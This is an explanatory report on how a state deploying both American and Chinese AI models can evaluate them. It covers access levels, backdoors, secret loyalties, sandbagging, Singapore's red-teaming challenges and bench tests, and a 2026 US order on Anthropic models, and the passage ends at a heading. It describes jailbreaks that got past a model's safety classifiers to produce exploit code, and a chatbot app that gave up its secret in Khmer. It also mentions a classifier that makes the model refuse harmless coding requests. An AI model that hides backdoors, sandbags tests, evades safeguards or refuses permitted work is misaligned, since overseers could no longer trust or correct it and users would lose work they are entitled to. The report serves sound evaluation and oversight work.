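# How a State That Deploys Both American and Chinese AI Models Can Evaluate Them

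## Hedging states, safety evaluations and levels of model access

The most capable general-purpose AI models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere use these models through online services or, where the developer allows it, download them. Some would rather not choose a side, so a ministry might draft its letters with an American model while a state hospital runs a Chinese one on its own computers. Someone then has to check whether each model is safe for its work through a safety evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, what it refuses, and how it behaves when someone attacks or misuses it.

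A hedging state is one that deploys AI from both the United States and China and avoids depending wholly on either. The nearest established term is "AI middle power". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to places that host no developer of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) but matter as markets or regional rule-makers. The terms overlap, but a middle power that buys only American models is not hedging. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares this kind of balancing to India's recent approach of keeping tolerable relations with China and close ties to American technology companies. It also warns that middle powers control neither the chips nor the models, so their access depends on American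 and Chinese trade policy.

### Why borrowed test results fall short

The cheapest option would be to read what the suppliers' governments publish. The American government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) quotes CAISI's mandate since 2025, which includes "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" and the possibility of backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour deliberately put into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, writes that CAISI's work with foreign institutes aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

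CAISI's measurements may be perfectly sound, but under that wording it has no instructions to search for American backdoors in American models, which a hedging state also wants to know about. A Chinese government body testing Chinese models would raise the same doubt about Chinese backdoors.

Even an honest result may not apply to the way a state uses a model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the context a result belongs to, because one test may represent a typical user and another a specialist or a criminal. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* likewise says tests should fit the domain, the use and the audience. An English-language test built around American office workers provides little evidence of how a model will perform in a clinic whose patients write in Malay. Brundage,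 Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it.

### Five questions

A hedging state has at least five questions to ask about a model, and a good answer to one does not help predict the answers to the others.

Most official testing looks first at dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, so a low score can result from a weak test as well as a weak model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore tells evaluators to decide whether they want to measure best-case performance or performance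 under expected use.

Separate tests measure the strength of safeguards. Testers attack the model's refusals and filters, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse), to see which hold. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, a tester cannot tell from the refusals alone whether it has excellent safeguards or lacks the chemical information to answer.

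Suppliers give less attention to reliability in local languages and uses, since most of these languages are small markets for them. Testing it requires local people. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili for a 2025 international exercise.

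Political slant is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one government's or party's account of events. A hedging state has reason to check both suppliers' models for it. A model can pass every ordinary safety test and still slant what schoolchildren read about a border dispute.

The last question is about hidden behaviour. Backdoors are the best-known kind. Another is the secret loyalty, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. A third is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which also makes the answer to the capability question unreliable.

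### Levels of access

How many of these questions a tester can answer depends on what the developer hands over. In ascending order:

1. Public API. The tester sends inputs to the provider's online interface and reads the outputs, like any other customer, with the provider's filters and usage limits in place.
2. API with safeguards off. The provider supplies a version with refusals and filters disabled, so that testers can measure full capability. Some providers also show the model's written reasoning.
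3. Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on examples of their own choosing, usually still through the provider's servers.
4. Full weights. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. The holder can also read its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and alter any part of it.
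5. Weights with training records. The developer adds the training data or a detailed account of it, along with code, documentation and the results of its own tests.

Researchers classify the same levels of access by colour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to outputs alone "black-box", full access to the system's workings "white-box", and anything between "grey-box". It calls access to training records and similar material "outside-the-box". Fine-tuning is hard to place in this scheme. That paper lists it among the techniques that need white-box access or something close to it, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box, and OpenAI has offered it to customers through its API.

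In an intermediate arrangement that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, a developer lets testers run whatever analysis they like on a model that stays on the developer's servers. This permits nearly every technique that possession of the weights does. The testers cannot copy the model, however, so the developer or its government can end their access at any time, leaving the hedging state with a report on a model it can no longer examine.

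Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out details of its architecture, and that deeper access makes the weights easier to steal. They think secure facilities and contracts can manage most of these risks. An American company may be more reluctant to grant such access when the tester is a government that also does business with Chinese AI firms.

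The table matches the five levels of access to the five questions. The entries on capability, safeguards and hidden behaviour follow the techniques that Casper et al. and Charnock et al. assign to each kind of access. The entries on local reliability and slant are inferred from the same techniques.

| Access | Dangerous capability | Strength of safeguards | Local reliability | Political slant | Hidden behaviour |
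|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Lower bound only, since refusals mask the rest | Yes, for the service on sale | Yes | Yes, where it shows in answers | Mostly no: testers must happen on the trigger |
| API, safeguards off | Much better estimate | Yes, and shows how much the safeguards hold back | Little gain | Separates the model's slant from the filters' | Little gain |
| Fine-tuning | Firmer upper bound | Shows whether further training strips refusals | Shows whether local data repairs the failures | Shows whether retraining shifts it | Sometimes brings dormant behaviour out |
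| Full weights | Firmest upper bound | Strongest attacks, but no view of filters on the provider's servers | Yes, on a fixed copy that the state can keep | Can reach bias that answers do not show | Partly: more techniques, no guarantee |
| Weights with training records | Adds what dangerous material the model studied | Adds how the developer trained and tested the refusals | Adds which languages the data covered | Can trace slant to its source in the data | Best chance, still no proof of absence |

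Two columns can be filled in with very little access. Anyone with an account and a few hundred good questions can learn a lot about how well a model handles Tamil. For testing safeguards, having the weights is in some ways worse than having an account, because a downloaded model lacks the filters that the provider runs on its own servers. A state that uses the hosted service therefore needs to test that service.

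### Why outputs are insufficient

The case against relying on outputs alone goes back to Casper and colleagues. Their main point is that a language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny selection, chosen by guessing what is relevant. This hardly matters for common faults. If a model goes wrong on one in a hundred Kiswahili questions, 300 random questions will expose the fault at least once with a probability of 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A backdoor can be much harder to find. If the trigger is one particular string of eight lowercase letters, there are 26⁸ possible strings, about 209 billion, and a tester who tries a million of them at random has roughly one chance in 209,000 of finding it.

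Casper and colleagues also object that testers who see only outputs cannot study the filters apart from the model. They add that a system may pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. This last problem is a practical concern when a foreign government tests through a public API, because the provider can log every question it sends.

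Evaluators may also miss sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites a preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent American evaluator. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

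Newer experiments mostly support the argument, with some exceptions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers questioned a model that concealed that its user was female, and tools that read its activations picked up strong signals for "female" as it refused to answer. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) is more relevant to slant. Its method changes a model's activations directly and measures how the predictions shift, and it often found substantial bias where an ordinary output test found little. A different output test then confirmed the bias, so someone who knew where to look could have found it in the answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) supports the use of training records. Output tests largely missed a loyalty the researchers had planted in a model, but a review of the training data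 identified the examples that had caused it.

On the other side, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output testing as the minimum for any audit. Output testing works on every kind of model and measures how the system will behave in use, which no one can claim for a pattern in the activations. *AuditBench* (2026) is the more serious challenge to white-box testing. It gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often the investigator identified behaviours deliberately hidden in test models. The best tools that used only outputs beat every tool that needed the model's internals. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models and left it roughly unchanged, at about a third, on another.

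Even a state that has a model's weights may not be able to tell whether or how the model was tampered with. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) had AI models look for a tampered language model by reading its weights as text, without running it. OpenAI's Astra flagged a model that had been poisoned during training in all ten runs, and one that had been poisoned after training in seven. It could often identify the suspicious model but not what the tampering did. A state that can also run the model should do better, because reading the weights without running the model is the hardest version of the task.

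*AuditBench* weakens the claim that white-box tools are currently better than output-based ones. It does less to weaken the claim that white-box access is better, because anyone who holds the weights can also use the output-based tools, as often as they like and without a provider watching. A hedging state loses nothing by having more access, but it should not expect the weights to settle whether a model has a backdoor. The experiments on planted backdoors give more reason for that caution.

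### AI institutes and the AEF-1 standard

AI institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI, do most of the public testing. Britain's had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The institutes' common network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, which its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so a hedging state that adopts the network's methods is using methods that one of its two suppliers had no part in writing.

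Few institutes can require developers to cooperate, so most must ask for access or test what is freely available. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to undergo evaluation. A draft EU regulation of March 2026, which Uuk describes and supports, would entitle the European Commission to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and to whatever access the provider's own employees have. The Commission could also order the provider to switch off logging that might track its tests.

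For those who have to ask, there is at least a standard to point to. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent testing organisations, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice of its launch in San Diego, lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio among others. Its AEF-1 standard of 2025 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. On the summary that Adan and colleagues give, there are four:

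- access: at least the freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally a view of its internals
- resources: enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests
- freedom of analysis: the evaluator decides the scope and methods and how to present the results
- transparency of method: readers learn how the evaluator reached its findings

Developers fall short most visibly on the time they give evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

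SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, explains how it applies the conditions. It asks for versions without safety filters, states in its public report where access fell short, and accepts no funding that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also undertakes to obey export controls, and a state that hires a private evaluator has to accept such legal limits from the evaluator's home country.

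An evaluation can meet AEF-1's conditions even if the evaluator could not repeat it the next year. Adan and colleagues make this point with the case of Kenya, whose researchers contributed tasks, translations and analysis to an exercise led by Singapore and Britain. There is no record that Kenya ran the models. Taking part in an evaluation is different from controlling one. A hedging state has control if it can choose which models to examine without the provider's approval, publish an embarrassing result, and still have access when the next version comes out.

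There is also a limit to what a state can learn from these evaluations. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the audited company, which is the kind of deception a state fears when it worries about a deliberate backdoor. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Closed American models and downloadable Chinese ones

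The strongest American models are closed-weight, so customers can use them only through a service the developer permits. The strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. In July 2025, AI Frontiers estimated that leading open models such as DeepSeek's were about half a year behind the frontier. Brundage and colleagues define frontier models to include those up to a year behind, so these models qualify.

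A hedging state can examine a Chinese model down to its weights without anyone's permission, and keep the exact copy it tested. With an American model, it starts as an ordinary customer and needs the developer's consent for deeper access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and of no frontier company that had disclosed more than an outline of its training data. This makes comparisons uneven, because evaluators who find a suspicious pattern in a Chinese model's weights may be unable to look for one in an American model's. The state also cannot count on continued access to new models or hosted services from either country. A US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and China's draft export rules of October 2026 put the future supply of downloadable weights in doubt.

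## What Singapore, the UAE, Malaysia and India deploy and test

Singapore's government programmers write code with an American model, and the country's national language programme builds on a Chinese one. Singapore also publishes some of its own test results. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia and India use both American and Chinese models too, in different combinations.

### American services in Singapore's government

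By November 2025, about 80 per cent of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used Pair Chat, the government's general-purpose chatbot, according to a parliamentary reply from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025). The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the state's software, puts it on every government-issued device. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) says that outside cloud providers keep no log of citizen data or sensitive government information from Pair. It doesn't name the models Pair uses, so it doesn't show which country they come from.

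More than 1,500 GovTech officers use Anthropic's Claude Code to build and maintain digital services, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). When Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October 2026, it did not yet host its frontier models there. Co-founder Benjamin Mann said the company was working to bring them "on soil" but gave no date, according to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026).

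On the same day, Anthropic and the ministry signed a memorandum of understanding that covers safety evaluation. It gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, so Singapore's testers can't rely on it to see a model before its public release. That week Anthropic also trained government and civil-society experts in evaluation, at a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. A developer is a good teacher because it knows its own models best, but evaluators trained by a supplier may also adopt its view of which risks matter.

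Singapore has also invested in Anthropic through GIC, its sovereign wealth fund. Koh reports that GIC first invested in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. This doesn't necessarily give GIC any say over the tests, but a Chinese developer with a poor score could reasonably raise it as a possible conflict of interest.

Other American firms have similar ties. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector under a 2026 agreement, and Google has a national partnership with the government. Both arrangements appear in *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital regulator. In August 2025, Google, GovTech, IMDA and the national cybersecurity agency opened a sandbox where they tested agents that operate a computer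 on a user's behalf. The four then wrote a white paper on their findings.

This closeness had limits. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners. In May MDDI told parliament that it did not assume it would "always have early access to every frontier model" and was working with partners who had Mythos to understand what it could do. Singapore's knowledge of the model's abilities was therefore partly second-hand. After the US order of June 2026, MDDI promised to diversify across several providers.

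Rules on data apply to any vendor. MDDI expects suppliers to encrypt government data and not retain it, and may require them to keep it in the country if it is sensitive enough. These rules protect the data officers enter into a model but don't help them judge its output.

In March 2025, opposition MP Gerald Giam asked whether the government would restrict DeepSeek on official devices, as some countries had. MDDI (2025) replied that the public sector judges technologies case by case on performance, security and resilience. The reply neither announced a ban nor showed that anyone in government was using DeepSeek. There is more evidence from NCS, a large government contractor owned by the telecoms group Singtel, which has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its own products. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that NCS's government customers were increasingly open to running downloaded models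 on their own machines, but this doesn't establish that any particular ministry has done so.

### SEA-LION and its Qwen base

The clearest case of Chinese AI in a Singaporean public project is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), a family of language models from AI Singapore, the national AI programme. In November 2025 the programme adopted Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, as the base for a new version. The SEA-LION model that Singapore put through a public test in 2024 was built on Google's Gemma 2, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents the change as a move away from Meta. Together, these sources indicate that the programme used base models from three makers in about a year, which suggests that changing the supplier of the base model is feasible.

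TechNode reports that Qwen's base model covers 119 languages and dialects, and that Alibaba Cloud said the model had received another 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Southeast Asian text for the project. AI Singapore supplied regional data and handled the evaluation. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*, the resulting model could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own benchmark for the region's languages.

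According to the model card for a later version from May 2026, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore started from the weights of Qwen3.6-27B and then used distillation, training the model to imitate a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. A political slant in Alibaba's models could therefore reach SEA-LION both through the starting weights and through the larger model it learned to imitate.

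AI Singapore tested this version on translation, summarising, question answering, reasoning and following instructions, running each evaluation eight times and averaging the results. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to judge open-ended conversation. The tests also included toxicity detection, which measures whether the model recognises toxic text, not whether it declines to write it. According to the model card, "The model has not been aligned for safety." The developers also did not test it against adversarial prompts.

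AI Singapore evaluates the model's reliability in local languages and leaves safeguards to whoever deploys it. That is defensible for a research release, provided deployers do that work. The tests on the model card do not cover political slant or hidden behaviour, even though AI Singapore is unusually well placed to check for both because it has the weights and the records of its own stage of training.

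AI Singapore may have less to build on for future versions. In November 2026 Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen without releasing the weights, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026). AI Singapore can keep using the weights it has already downloaded, but those will become outdated.

### The AI Safety Institute and the red-teaming challenges

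In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute. The institute's mandate is mainly scientific and covers testing methods, safer model design, ways to verify AI-generated content, and policy advice. It represents Singapore in the international network of institutes and helps lead the network's joint tests. Developers don't need its approval to sell a model.

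IMDA ran the best-known public test, a red-teaming exercise it organised with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and record what works. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person and more than 300 people joined online.

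The exercise tested for cultural bias in ordinary use. In workshops before the event, the experts helped decide which stereotypes mattered most in each country; India, for instance, added caste to the standard list. The organisers told participants to write as a well-meaning user would, and annotators checked the flagged answers against written guidelines. In one half-day session the participants found 1,335 biased responses, 86 per cent of which took only one prompt. Questions that invited a flattering stereotype worked especially well; for example, a model would pick a province when asked which one in South Korea had the prettiest people.

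IMDA reports that 69.4 per cent of the successes came from prompts in regional languages and 30.6 per cent from prompts in English. Those shares depend on how many prompts people wrote in each language and how well they spoke it, as IMDA partly concedes. *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (Chia, 2025) provides a better comparison, with rates for the 5,313 answers in the full evaluation. About two in three answers in regional languages were biased, against nearly half in English, though there was no significant gap for Hindi or Chinese. Even these rates overstate how often a typical user would encounter bias, because the participants were looking for it.

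Four models took part: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, and the Gemma-based SEA-LION. None was Chinese, although the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was one of the nine partner institutes. Chia explains that the developers had answered an open call, and that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots were also missing. An open call helps maintain good relations with companies, but it lets them decide whether to be tested. The organisers could have downloaded Qwen and tested it without waiting for its developer to volunteer.

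A second challenge in 2026 tested applications rather than models. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to break an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed its secret immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. This was one participant and one app, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction matches the 2024 results. This time the Chinese partner was Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the supporting model developers were Google and AI Singapore.

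### How the Responsible AI Bench works

The challenges are held only occasionally, but GovTech also runs a standing public leaderboard, *Responsible AI Bench*, which had tested 79 models by August 2026 and listed 50 of them. It covers both American and Chinese models, including at least six versions of Alibaba's Qwen. GovTech sorts closed American models into size classes using Anthropic's and Google's tier names, and it runs the same three tests on every model.

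**Refusal of harmful requests.** GovTech draws 50 hostile prompts from RabakBench, a collection of about 5,300 items described in *Lost in Localization* (2025). The source material comes from Singaporean web forums and red-teaming, and much of it is in Singlish, the local English creole. GovTech places the prompts in four settings: a general chatbot, a physics tutor asked about improvised weapons, a careers adviser asked to write a job scam, and a tool for writing job advertisements asked to break Singapore's fair-employment guidelines. Another language model classifies each reply as reject, reframe (turn the request into something safe) or engage. The score is the share of replies classified as reject or reframe, and it averaged 87 per cent across the models tested.

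**Saying "I don't know".** Many government chatbots look up an official document and answer from it, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. To test this design, GovTech took 331 question-and-answer pairs from four Singapore policy documents. An early version of its *Responsible AI Benchmark* lists their subjects as immigration, the state pension scheme, public health insurance and driving theory. For each question, the testers remove only the passage that contains the answer. The model has instructions to cite a source or say "I don't know", so without that passage it should say "I don't know". A judging model checks whether it did and, if it answered instead, grades the answer's accuracy on three levels.

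GovTech repeats this with specific and open-ended questions, and supplies the documents in two ways. The first gives the model being tested all the remaining text. The second has a model draft a hypothetical answer and fetches passages that resemble it, so the model being tested sees material that looks relevant but isn't sufficient. The average score was 58 per cent, far below the average for refusals, and the weakest model scored 24 per cent. This is probably the most useful column in the table for an agency that wants to answer citizens' questions about their pensions.

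**Equal treatment.** The models write school testimonials for 3,520 invented students whose profiles differ only in names that suggest a gender and one of four ethnicities: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian. Software measures how positive and how formal each testimonial is, and sorts its adjectives into seven groups, such as leadership and sociability. GovTech then fits a regression for each measure. With male and Chinese as the reference groups, for example, it would be

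score = a + b₁·female + b₂·Malay + b₃·Indian + b₄·Eurasian + error

Each b is the average difference that the name makes. The disparity score is the largest b that is statistically significant, so lower is better. This can understate the gap between two groups. If Malay names lowered the score by 0.2 and Indian names raised it by 0.2, the two groups would be 0.4 apart, but the largest b would be 0.2.

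The refusal column needs the most careful reading. GovTech divides the models into thirds, with the top third at 88 per cent or above and the bottom third at 84 or below. If each model answers 50 prompts in total, a score of 87 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points either way. With 50 prompts in each of the four settings, the margin is still nearly five. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this because every model gets the same prompts, but a different set of 50 could easily put a model in a different third. The cut-offs also depend on which models GovTech has tested. In June 2026, when it had tested 68, a model needed 90 per cent to reach the top third.

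With that caution, the six Qwen versions scored between 81 and 95 per cent on refusals and averaged about 87.5, almost exactly the field average. This test gives no sign that Alibaba's models as a group are less safe than the rest. The spread within the family matters more to a hedging state, because an agency can infer little about a version's score from its maker. Qwen3-32B, the base of SEA-LION's November 2025 version, scored lowest of the six, and the large "thinking" version scored highest.

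All three tests reward caution. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would rank first, because it would refuse every harmful request, abstain whenever the answer was missing and write the same useless testimonial for every student. The benchmark's results therefore only make sense alongside a measure of how useful a model is.

GovTech needs only API access to run these tests, which is why it can cover so many models from both countries. But the bench has no test of cyber or biological capability, and even the physics tutor only shows whether a model declines. The bench also has no search for backdoors and no test of political slant, although the same method would work well for political slant.

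In its guide to responsible AI, GovTech tells officials to test individual applications with Litmus, its safety-testing software, before launch and to add filters from a companion product, Sentinel. Such filters could make a SEA-LION model with no safety training of its own acceptable, and testing the whole application would show whether they do.

### The UAE, Malaysia and India

The UAE relies on American infrastructure, while its researchers also build on Chinese model weights. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, accepted US$1.5 billion from Microsoft in April 2024, with security assurances that the American and Emirati governments helped negotiate. In May 2025 G42 joined OpenAI, Oracle and others in announcing Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's public services app, TAMM, uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025 G42 and the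 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model whose first version was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided that it met security and reporting requirements. Such terms apply to the hardware, whichever model runs on it. An evaluator in Abu Dhabi may hold a Chinese model's weights outright and still run them on machines that its government obtained on American terms.

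On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, alongside a system based on DeepSeek. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's. Less than a week before the announcement, the United States had warned that using Ascend chips could breach its export controls. The objection was to the chips, and DeepSeek can run on other hardware, so Malaysia could give up the Huawei servers and keep the model.

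In January 2025 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian machines. Hosting the models in India keeps users' questions out of China, but it doesn't remove any slant or hidden behaviour in the weights. The finance ministry was warier, and that same week it told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices to protect confidentiality.

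Vaishnaw also announced an AI Safety Institute, organised as a hub-and-spoke network with universities and other research bodies. Its early themes, such as deepfake detection and bias, relate more to harms Indians already encounter than to the dangerous-capability testing that the British and American institutes emphasise. IMDA reported after the 2024 challenge that IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, was considering a similar exercise in Indian languages beyond Hindi.

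### Capacity to test

Computing power is unlikely to limit testing in these four states. According to its model card, AI Singapore's 27-billion-parameter model needs about 51 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one high-end chip. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. When Vaishnaw made his announcement, India planned to have 18,693 chips in its national computing pool, so setting aside a dozen for tests would take very little capacity from its start-ups.

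Qualified testers are harder to find. Testing a model in Khmer or Tamil requires fluent speakers who also understand how models fail, and the 2024 challenge drew its 54 experts from institutes in nine countries. IMDA calls human red-teaming and annotation "very resource-intensive" and wants to automate more of it. Universiti Sains Malaysia and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras were partners in both challenges. Their researchers gained experience and a shared method, but IMDA chose the subject and published the results. Singapore is the only one of the four countries in the international network of AI institutes, so the others lack its regular way to learn about other governments' test methods.

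Legal power is the weakest point. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped were in binding law, and Singapore also relies on voluntary arrangements. Its regulator prefers to write guidance with companies, including Google and China's Tencent, which both contributed case studies to its 2026 framework for AI agents. Such cooperation has brought the regulator training, red-teaming projects and a memorandum, but no right to inspect a closed model if the developer refuses.

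## The US order of June 2026 and foreign access to American models

A government can stop a developer from cooperating even when the developer wants to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them. The order, which the department withdrew 18 days later, also covered foreign safety testers.

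### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

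Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the main demand, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

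Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic explained on 30 June that Americans lost the models too because the order took effect at once and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

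Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that those who lost access under the ban included cyber defenders from America's international partners, the people Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to help.

The danger of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but a hedging state with Amazon's report could itself have checked the claim about Kimi, since no American order restricts a Chinese model.

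In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline.

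Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. If the block rate were exactly 99 per cent and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic also says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

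CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores, methods or number of attempts, so a foreign government learns the verdict but little that would help it repeat the tests. If Anthropic's account is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the ban, so a good test result evidently doesn't guarantee continued access.

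Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. According to Bove, Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The only change to the model's behaviour that Anthropic describes is the classifier for hacking requests, but this remark gives a hedging state a reason to rerun its tests for political slant on the restored version.

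Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its international partners, and on 9 July Quartz (2026) described the model as open only to a narrow set of American organisations. Mythos 5 is the more useful of the two for capability tests because it has lighter safeguards.

### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

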